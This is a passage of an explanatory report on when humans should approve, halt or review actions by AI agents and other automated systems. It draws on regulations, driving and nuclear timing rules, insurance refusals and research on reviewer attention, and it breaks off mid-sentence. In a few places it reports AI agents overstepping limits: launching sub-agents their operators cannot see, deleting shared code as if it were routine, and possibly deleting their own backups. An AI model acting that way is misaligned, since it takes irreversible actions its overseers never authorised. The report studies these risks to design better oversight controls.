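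The opening post argues that an agent's risks arise from what it does with its tools, so every consequential action needs a recorded decision to allow it, refuse it or send it to a human. The post's example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless alone, but together they let an attacker copy the data and destroy the original. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, adds that a human need not approve every action. Software would score each one and pass a small share to a person, much as banks do with transactions.

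Remy Wehrung, another participant, gives priority to the permissions. Wehrung argues that because an agent acts within limits that people have set, the deployer should have to justify granting those three permissions together. Wehrung accepts that some control is necessary while the agent runs, but warns that referring every action to a supervisor would amount to perpetual prior authorisation.

Article 14 requires oversight of the system during use, which favours looking at the agent as a whole, but it also requires the power to override an output, which favours looking at individual results. It doesn't require a recorded decision for each action, so the standard in the opening post is probably stricter than the law. But approving the agent's permissions in advance isn't enough on its own. If the agency lets the agent read and compare records freely but holds the deletion for a caseworker,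 it has a good case on either reading.

Some other laws apply to a particular act, however many steps lead up to it. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, covers a solely automated decision to stop a claimant's benefit. The timing of that decision is less certain after the SCHUFA ruling, because if the deletion simply follows the list of duplicates, a court might find that the decision was made when the agent put the claimant's record on the list. An agent that trades shares must comply with the limits on each order, like any other trading program.

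### What a stop can still reach

A stop button prevents an agent's next action but doesn't reverse the previous ones. If a caseworker halts the clean-up at step 200, the agency loses nothing. If the caseworker halts it halfway through step 399, 3,000 records may already be gone. After step 400, the payment provider may also have removed people from its next payment run.

It may also be hard to stop everything the agent has started. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agents may launch other agents to handle parts of a task, in ways their operators can't always see. An operator who halts the first agent may therefore leave another one deleting records.

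The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets standards for government technology, calls for kill switches and rollback to halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. Rollback can restore the agency's own records, but it can't remove an email from someone else's inbox. IMDA similarly notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations to others, such as when an agent enters into a contract.

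In a comment on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), another Futurium post, Royce Priem argues that the powers to override and stop a system assume that there is still time to intervene. An organisation should therefore be able to show that the system's action could still be reversed when the person intervened. Most current tools, in Priem's view, can show only that an override occurred. In the database example, a log entry that a caseworker pressed "stop" at 15:02 proves little unless the log also records whether the deletion had finished by then.

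### Approval by type of action

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and published a revised version in May. IMDA recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, and gives four kinds of example:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
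- actions beyond a limit the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The framework also recommends that the system refuse an action if the human supervisors are unreachable, or if the action is of a new kind for which nobody has set a policy. This is clearer than Article 14, but SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes the framework as a set of guidelines, so ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law.

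IMDA includes case studies from companies that already sort actions this way. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a human could realistically review it. An agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, including those for password resets and access. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

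A reviewer checks a selection of the fully automated requests every two weeks. Dayos considers this enough because every action in the group is reversible and errors leave no lasting damage. That seems too optimistic. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, that person may copy confidential files before the company withdraws it. Similarly, restarting a benefit payment doesn't undo an eviction that happened because the payment stopped.

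How long an approval lasts also matters. By default, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely, while permission to edit them expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer that may delete files, can be permanent for a project. A user who approves such a command in March may therefore see no request when the agent runs it in June. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again if a previously approved command looks suspicious.

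The Australian Signals Directorate and partner cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand recommend preventing AI agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. CISA (2026), one of the American co-authors, announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that should have checkpoints. A request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a human has reviewed and approved it, so the logs are not deleted if nobody responds.

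These agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would have few high-impact actions to approve. The agencies still give detailed advice on approval, so they seem to expect that many companies won't follow it strictly. The guidance is general and creates no legal duties. In August 2026, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a human review, approve and monitor agents' actions.

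The Digital Transformation Agency's standards for the Australian government are worded more firmly. They state that oversight "must be maintained" with a human in or on the loop, and they list human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions among the measures. Since a human on the loop need not approve anything beforehand, an agency could still let a deletion go ahead unless a human objects within a set time.

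On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration and two other authorities issued a policy document on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reproduces in full. The document calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the final say even over what an agent does autonomously. That final say has little effect on an irreversible action unless the user can exercise it before the agent acts.

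The Chinese document doesn't sort actions such as payments or deletions into these groups. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as a set of high-level opinions that prepare for a policy framework. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as registration, testing and recalls.

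The main proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 concern approval of a model before its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Nobody would have to approve the database deletion under that requirement. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could encourage developers to build in checkpoints, but liability arises only after the agent has acted.

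| Source | What it provides on timing | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Prior approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and refusal if no human is reachable | No |
| Joint guidance from five countries | Prior approval for high-impact actions | No |
| Australian government standard | Human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions | Worded as a requirement for government agencies |
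| China's policy document | Some decisions reserved for users, others subject to their authorisation | Sets policy for regulators to develop |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Power to intervene during use, with no set moment | Yes, for stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| US MONITOR Act | Approval of the model before release | No, still a proposal |

### How often people approve and interrupt

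The best public data on how people supervise AI agents come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It examines whole sessions of Claude Code, which asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. It also examines 998,481 randomly selected tool calls, which are single actions taken by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

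Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

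That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the interruptions prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users may also have taken on harder tasks as they gained experience, which would call for more interruptions anyway.

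Among the tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 in this sample, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, a person who approved only the irreversible steps in a 400-step run would get about three requests instead of 400. The database clean-up has one or two irreversible steps, depending on whether the payment provider can still ignore the new list.

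Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't read most of the underlying data. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is probably too high. Some of the actions may have been tests with no real effects. Claude also classified each tool call separately, so it would miss a sequence whose overall result can't be undone even though each action can. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often test and correct the work before release. The sample covers only one company's models.

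Other figures suggest that few requests deserve refusal, or that users approve most of those that do. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93 per cent approval rate for agents' permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the rate alone doesn't prove automation bias. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier decides whether to block actions that simpler rules don't settle. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode. This spares users many requests, but the figures don't show how many dangerous actions the classifier allowed.

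Anthropic argues from its data that regulators shouldn't require humans to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the data do support it for routine steps. They don't support dropping approval for irreversible actions. If these make up only 0.8 per cent of actions, requiring approval for them would create little friction for users.

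### Three ways to supervise the clean-up

**Approval at every step.** At 30 seconds each, the 400 requests take the caseworker three hours and 20 minutes to approve. They can catch the mistake at step 12 if they realise that two claimants may share a name and date of birth, but the rule looks sensible and the database is still intact. By the time the agent asks to delete the records, the caseworker has clicked "approve" 398 times and may well do so again.

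If the agent needs approval only before deletion, it works alone until step 399 and then waits. If its request reads "Delete 6,000 duplicates?", the caseworker has nothing to judge. If the request includes the list, the caseworker can check 100 randomly chosen records against national insurance numbers, which takes 20 minutes at 12 seconds each. Since 5 per cent of the records are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. The caseworker can then reject the whole list and have the rule corrected.

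Step 400 also needs approval because it sends information outside the agency. A caseworker who approved only the deletion might not know that the agent was about to contact the payment provider.

**Review afterwards, with a backup.** The agent deletes the records at 3 p.m. on Monday, and the last backup is from 2 a.m. that day. On Tuesday the provider pays everyone except the 300 people whose records are missing, and the first of them complain on Thursday. Restoring the whole database would erase more than three days of legitimate changes, so the agency has to find the 300 records among the 6,000 deleted ones and copy them back. By then, some claimants have already missed their rent. If the agency keeps backups for only 30 days, a claimant who notices the error after 40 days may find that no copy is left.

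Approval before the deletion is the best of these arrangements here, if the caseworker gets the list and has time to check it. The agency should still keep the backup, because the caseworker can approve a bad list.

### When the agent can't tell what is irreversible

Requiring approval for certain types of action seems to depend on someone recognising an irreversible action in advance, and agents do this unreliably. The agent in Anthropic's example treated deleting shared code as part of an ordinary tidy-up. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it won't ask before an irreversible action that it has mistaken for a routine one.

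The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators decide when human approval is required, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. IMDA prefers technical controls to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". For example, the database server could reject every delete command that lacks a caseworker's code, even if the agent has classified the deletion as reversible.

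But a fixed list of commands has gaps. The agent could overwrite 6,000 records with blanks, which counts as editing rather than deleting. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, so a deletion may look like any other click. Tencent also warns that a second, unapproved instruction can be attached to a command the user has approved for downloading documents. A better list would also include effects, such as any change to more than 100 records. The system should refuse anything the list doesn't cover until a person has considered it.

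Delays help when nobody can predict which deletions are wrong. The server could mark records for deletion but keep them active for 14 days, during which a caseworker can object. This works only if the payment program also treats the marked records as active; otherwise, claimants lose their payments on the first day of the objection window. Outgoing emails could also wait in a queue for 10 minutes, although an urgent warning would then arrive late.

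Backups also need to be automatic. Before any large deletion, the server could copy the affected records to a place where the agent can't change them. An agent that can change the backup might well delete it too when told to remove duplicates. The joint guidance recommends similar isolation for logs.

People can set payment limits in advance. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, the human resources director sets a ceiling before each monthly payroll run, and secure hardware blocks any payment the agent attempts outside the authorised limits. As with trading limits, a wrong payment below the ceiling can still go through.

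Once an agent has sent data to an outsider, neither a backup nor a later delay can make it confidential again. Exports of personal data therefore belong on the list of actions that need prior approval, even though they don't change any records in the database.

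## How much time does a person need, and do any rules grant it?

Drivers usually need several seconds to take over from an automated car, and a nuclear control room crew may need half an hour to understand an accident. Rules in both fields allow for this time and specify what the machine does in the meantime. General oversight rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act set no minimum time. But time alone isn't enough. Doctors with more than 10 minutes per case still follow wrong advice from software, and most patients never appeal when their insurer refuses a treatment.

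### Ten seconds for the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The first version limited these cars to 60 km/h, and the limit is now 130 km/h.

When the car detects a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks, it must issue a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take over. The car then follows a fixed sequence:

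1. It keeps driving and immediately switches off any film or game on its built-in screens.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more intense.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts to bring itself to a stop, but normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the first signal.
4. Once it has stopped, it stays there until somebody drives it away manually.

The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the first 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking it should aim for, it needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. The driver therefore has about 19 seconds. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must signal early enough to stop before that point, which at this speed means at least 520 metres ahead.

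The regulation does not guarantee the 10 seconds in the worst cases. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately. Stopping isn't always safe, because a car that can't reach the hard shoulder may stop in its own lane.

The car must also check that the driver could respond, by detecting at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore be unavailable for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. This is tolerable only because the car can drive safely during that time.

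The regulation governs vehicle approval and leaves the driver's duties to national law. In Germany, for example, the driver must take over without delay when the system signals.

The regulation doesn't explain why it allows 10 seconds. Earlier UN discussions about automated steering used smaller figures. GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015) records a proposal for two to four seconds, depending on the situation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group then agreed on four seconds for normal conditions. The 10-second limit looks like a round number with a safety margin.

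### How long drivers actually take

For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had only been watching the road took a median of about 4.5 seconds, and those who had been reading took about six. But times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car under Regulation 157 would have started to brake before the slowest driver responded, and perhaps would have stopped.

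A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found a lower average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of these studies tested emergencies, in which drivers react faster. The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Holding a phone or doing a visual task made drivers slower. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more where the average was longer, so a rule based on the average would give many drivers too little time in the conditions where they need more.

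Newer research gives the 10-second figure mixed support. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, review studies that put the average takeover time at about 5.6 seconds in non-urgent situations. Some of the research they cite suggests that seven seconds may be enough for a safe response and that drivers perform best with more than 10. One study found 10 seconds adequate for a simple road blockage, while another suggested that it might be too short for someone reading or using a tablet. Hua and colleagues conclude that no takeover time is universally accepted as safe.

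The disagreement is partly about what counts as taking over. A driver can grab the wheel after five seconds without having noticed the lorry in the next lane. In a 2014 simulator study that Hua and colleagues cite, drivers needed 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to control the car steadily. Japanese research by Sato found that after a request to monitor the road, drivers looked ahead more and more for about five to 20 seconds.

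Regulation 157 only partly deals with this. When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the car can check that they are looking at the road or a mirror before it hands over, but this doesn't show whether they have understood the traffic. Simulator studies may exaggerate the delay, since drivers have responded faster on real roads and after some practice.

No single time limit can suit every driver, so what the car does when a driver responds late matters a great deal. If 95 per cent of drivers responded within 10 seconds, one car in 20 would begin to stop by itself. Stopping could cause accidents on a busy motorway, but it is much safer than switching off the steering after 10 seconds.

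Regulators have also begun to approve cars without relying on a driver. In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules require the manufacturer to present evidence that the system is safe and to have an organisation that manages the system's risks.

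### Thirty minutes in the control room

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically when a fault develops quickly, and that no human action should then be necessary for about 30 minutes. These systems must therefore be able to keep the plant safe on their own during that time, for instance with a large enough supply of cooling water.

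Staff may start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States shows why. Within five minutes of its start, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water that had begun to flow automatically. The reactor core later partly melted.

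ONR's 30-minute figure is based on the reasoning that people make most mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face stress and many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The rule pushes designers to build systems that don't depend on people then. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for each plant and accident.

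The plant's owner must still show that the crew can finish in time. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and five to start a pump, and the pump must be running within 33 minutes of the alarm. They would finish after 17 minutes, with 16 to spare. But under the 30-minute convention, the owner normally can't count on operator action before minute 30, and so has to assume that the pump starts at minute 35. The design then misses the 33-minute limit, and the owner has to automate the pump or change the plant so that it stays safe for longer without the pump.

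The convention varies slightly between regulators. ONR starts counting when the control room receives the warning, while the association of Western European nuclear regulators starts at the event, so if a fault takes five minutes to trigger an alarm, the crew has only 25 minutes left under the European rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve.

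British inspectors may accept less than 30 minutes for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and the safe response is always to stop the crane. This exception is sensible because it depends on how hard the decision is. It would not cover a caseworker who has to find out why an employer reported an unusual wage.

### The American search for a number

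The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began considering its own time limit in 1978. The NRC's *Item B-17* records an early assessment, which assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 times in the stressful first phase and once in 1,000 times later, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 times. The NRC described the uncertainties as very large. In 2000 it closed the issue without a new requirement, because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

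The American Nuclear Society had meanwhile developed a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to an early report for the NRC, the society recognised in its draft that adequate data were lacking but that designers and regulators needed guidelines. The 1984 edition set simple timing rules with conservative margins, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the times in the 1994 edition.

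| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 + *n* minutes | 7 minutes |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + *n* minutes | 14 minutes |
| Between once in 100 and once in a million years | 20 minutes | 5 + *n* minutes | 26 minutes |

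The standard allows more time for rarer events, presumably because crews find unfamiliar problems harder to recognise. Its figures come from measurements of crews in simulators, which are a better basis than a round number, and are set at the 95 per cent level to cover slow crews as well as average ones. But in 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the NRC not to use this standard to resolve Generic Issue B-17, because the technical basis was not available for review (*Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, 2000).

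Lee and colleagues, who work for a company that designs Korean nuclear plants, argue that a flat 30 minutes is too cautious. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would take 30 minutes to deal with a break in a particular coolant pipe, while the analysis for the American plant on which the design was based assumed 10. Under the longer assumption, the pipe leaks for 20 more minutes, so the calculated accident is worse and the plant may need costlier equipment. This gives a designer a reason to prefer the shorter assumption.

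Some US nuclear plants rely on fast human action. An industry paper with comments by the NRC (2008) lists approved cases in which operators must shut down a reactor or start an emergency water supply in less than 15 minutes. An NRC reviewer asked in the margin whether the 15 minutes began with the event or with the alarm. Without knowing which, readers can't tell how long operators have to think.

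The NRC has also rejected times that a plant could not support with evidence. According to its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the Salem plant in New Jersey changed how its emergency cooling switched from one water source to another, and assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes for this after a small leak. The earlier procedure involved more than 10 manual actions. At the standard's minimum of one minute each, 10 actions would leave 1.3 minutes to notice the alarm and decide what to do. The plant had tested its crews, but its simulator could not reproduce the most difficult case, in which a valve failed to close automatically.

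The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), the current edition of the standard, covers methods for calculating, validating and documenting the time required for manual actions. Legislators could use this approach for human oversight in other fields. An agency would have to measure how long a proper check takes and show that its staff have that long, rather than give every caseworker a fixed 30 minutes.

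### Prior approval: 1.2 seconds or 12 minutes

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software identified claims for tests that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 refusals took about 10 seconds.

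Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped it pay claims for routine tests faster. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

That last point limits the harm, since a patient who has already had a test can at worst receive an unexpected bill. But it doesn't explain how a doctor could judge a claim in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each file, they would have needed 10,000 hours. Anyone who compared those totals could have seen, without examining any refusals, that the doctors were not reading the files.

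More time helps in some experiments. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' results with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong, participants with 25 seconds went against it more often than those with 10. The task was simple and the participants weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show how long a caseworker would need.

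AI errors can mislead even doctors who have far more time than Cigna's reviewers did. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or 12.5 minutes per case. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and knew about its risks. One group could consult correct suggestions from a language model, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent for its diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent.

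Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

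Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A caseworker may face the same problem when reviewing an accurate computer program's proposals to stop benefit payments. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the caseworker misses 30 per cent of those errors, three claimants wrongly lose their payments even though a person approved every stop.

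These experiments cover different tasks, and none shows that prior approval is useless. They do suggest that reviewers need a way to form their own view. For example, the caseworker could look at a payslip before seeing the program's result. Keeping the same screen open for longer would probably help much less. The same applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents.

### Concurrent intervention: the watcher's attention

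Human overseers rarely have to act, which makes it hard for them to keep paying attention. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed signs of submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. After that, their performance declined only slightly.

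Drivers of automated cars show a similar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Eric Greenlee and colleagues (2018) had people monitor a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and report vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. The drivers detected far fewer of these hazards and took longer to respond as the drive went on. So a supervisor may need more time to respond after an hour of monitoring than at the start.

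In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software failed to classify her correctly and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking down, apparently at a phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit her.

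An alert at the first detection would have given the driver about twice the average takeover time in Zhang's meta-analysis. The investigators identified the driver's failure to keep watching as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The company was relying on one person's constant attention to make up for software that couldn't reliably recognise a pedestrian.

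Alerts can reduce the need for constant attention, but only if somebody responds to them, as the unread emails at Knight Capital showed. People can also learn to ignore real alarms after too many false ones. Herrmann argues that people should have to monitor a system only on specific occasions, and that an organisation should redesign or replace a system that needs routine correction. For the benefit program, that could mean pausing automatically after 100 stops in an hour and waiting until a supervisor had looked at the figures, so that the supervisor would not have to watch the screen all night.

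### After-the-fact review: the appeals nobody makes

A reviewer who acts afterwards can take as long as necessary, but somebody has to ask for the review first. In the United States, insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans for older people and some disabled people, decided nearly 53 million requests to approve care in 2024. They wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed their decision in about 81 per cent of those appeals.

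Out of 1,000 refusals, that means about 115 appeals and 93 reversals. Nobody reviews the other 885. The share of mistakes among those may be lower than 81 per cent, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some insurers may also have reversed refusals only because a doctor sent missing documents. But if 20 per cent of the 885 deserved reversal, 177 wrong refusals would remain, almost twice as many as the appeals corrected.

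Appeals are even rarer under plans bought through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of the refusals they reviewed on appeal. In an internal document that ProPublica obtained, Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would contest a refusal from its batch reviews.

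These figures cover refusals by people as well as by software, so they don't measure how often automated decisions are wrong. But they do show that a right to appeal achieves little if most people don't use it. Some patients may not know they can appeal, and others may be too ill or may give up after the first letter. The GDPR's right to human intervention also depends on the person requesting it.

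Appeals can also come too late. A Medicare Advantage plan normally has 30 days to decide an appeal about care the patient hasn't yet received, and 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient's health. The urgent procedure ties the deadline to the patient's condition, but it begins only when someone asks for it, and by then the patient may have waited for weeks.

### Green's case against oversight policies

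In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can provide this oversight effectively, and Green argues that most research contradicts this.

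Green's second argument is that such policies let an agency defend the use of an algorithm that would otherwise be too inaccurate or controversial, because the agency can point to a human overseer. When the algorithm then causes harm, the overseer may take the blame for decisions that the agency and its supplier made. On this argument, an ineffective safeguard is worse than none because it gives people false confidence.

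Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Other researchers share much of the diagnosis but are more hopeful. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where overseers are responsible for harm they can't prevent. They argue that oversight can work if the overseers are competent, the technology makes errors visible and the organisation provides clear responsibilities and enough time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for the individual overseer: the power to change the outcome, sufficient understanding, self-control and the right intentions.

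These frameworks would rule out much of what is now called oversight. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds per file has the power to change the outcome but hardly any understanding of the case. But the frameworks don't specify how much time is enough, and they are mostly arguments about what should work. Gaube and colleagues themselves write that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

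The best evidence for human oversight comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

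Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied the same hotline. They found that if staff had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's own decisions reduced the gap to nine points. This shows that the staff did more than approve the score, though it doesn't prove that each decision was right.

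The hotline staff could notice when a score made no sense because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Many reviewers lack this kind of separate information. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had it in the mammogram itself, but many still deferred to the suggestion. Separate information therefore seems to help but not to be enough on its own. An organisation can't know whether its staff will notice errors or defer to the system without testing them.

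This makes Green's burden of proof more convincing than a general verdict for or against human oversight. The welfare agency could use planted errors, as AESIA suggests, to measure how many wrong stops its caseworkers catch and how long a proper check takes. Suppose the test shows that they catch most errors when they have 10 minutes to call the employer. A caseworker with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The agency would need nine caseworkers to check those files, or a program that proposes fewer stops.

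## Does the required timing follow how irreversible the harm is?

The required timing follows irreversibility in some fields but not in others. Canada's federal government and California's insurance law require a person to decide before certain lasting harms can occur. US weapons policy and medical device rules let machines act without a person approving each action, even when the harm is death. The system's speed, the number of decisions it makes and the habits of each field's regulators explain much of the difference.

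Nine caseworkers who check every payment before it is stopped cost the agency far more than one who answers complaints. Economists and judges have both offered a reason to accept that expense, which is that a later correction may not make up for the loss.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) argued that people who expect to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible. Henry's example was a ring road through public forests around Paris. A planner who fells the forest can't use what anyone later learns about its value. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open *option value*, or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

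Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out a simple model. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now or preserve it until later. Let *D* be the future benefit of developing the land and *P* the future benefit of preserving it, both uncertain. A planner who learns nothing in the meantime can only pick whichever has the higher average. One who learns the true values first can pick the better option every time. The option value is the difference:

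*option value = average of the higher of P and D − the higher of their two averages*

Option value can't be negative, because a planner who knows the facts can always make the same choice as one who doesn't. In Fisher and Hanemann's partly invented example, the land contains a wild grass that might help breeders grow perennial maize. They expect future benefits of $3.1 billion from development and only $0.76 billion from preservation. The option value is still $328 million, so the planner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

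The same reasoning applies to the benefit program. Suppose 5 per cent of its proposed stops are wrong. A correct stop saves €100, and a wrong one causes a loss of €1,000 that nobody can repair. Stopping every payment at once yields an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = €45 per case. If a payslip will show within a week whether the claimant is over the limit, the agency can wait and make only the correct stops, which yields an average of €95. The option value is the difference, €50. Even if the extra week costs €20 for each claimant who is over the limit, or €19 per case on average, waiting is still better. If the agency could later repair the whole loss, the option value would be zero.

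This argument depends on several premises:

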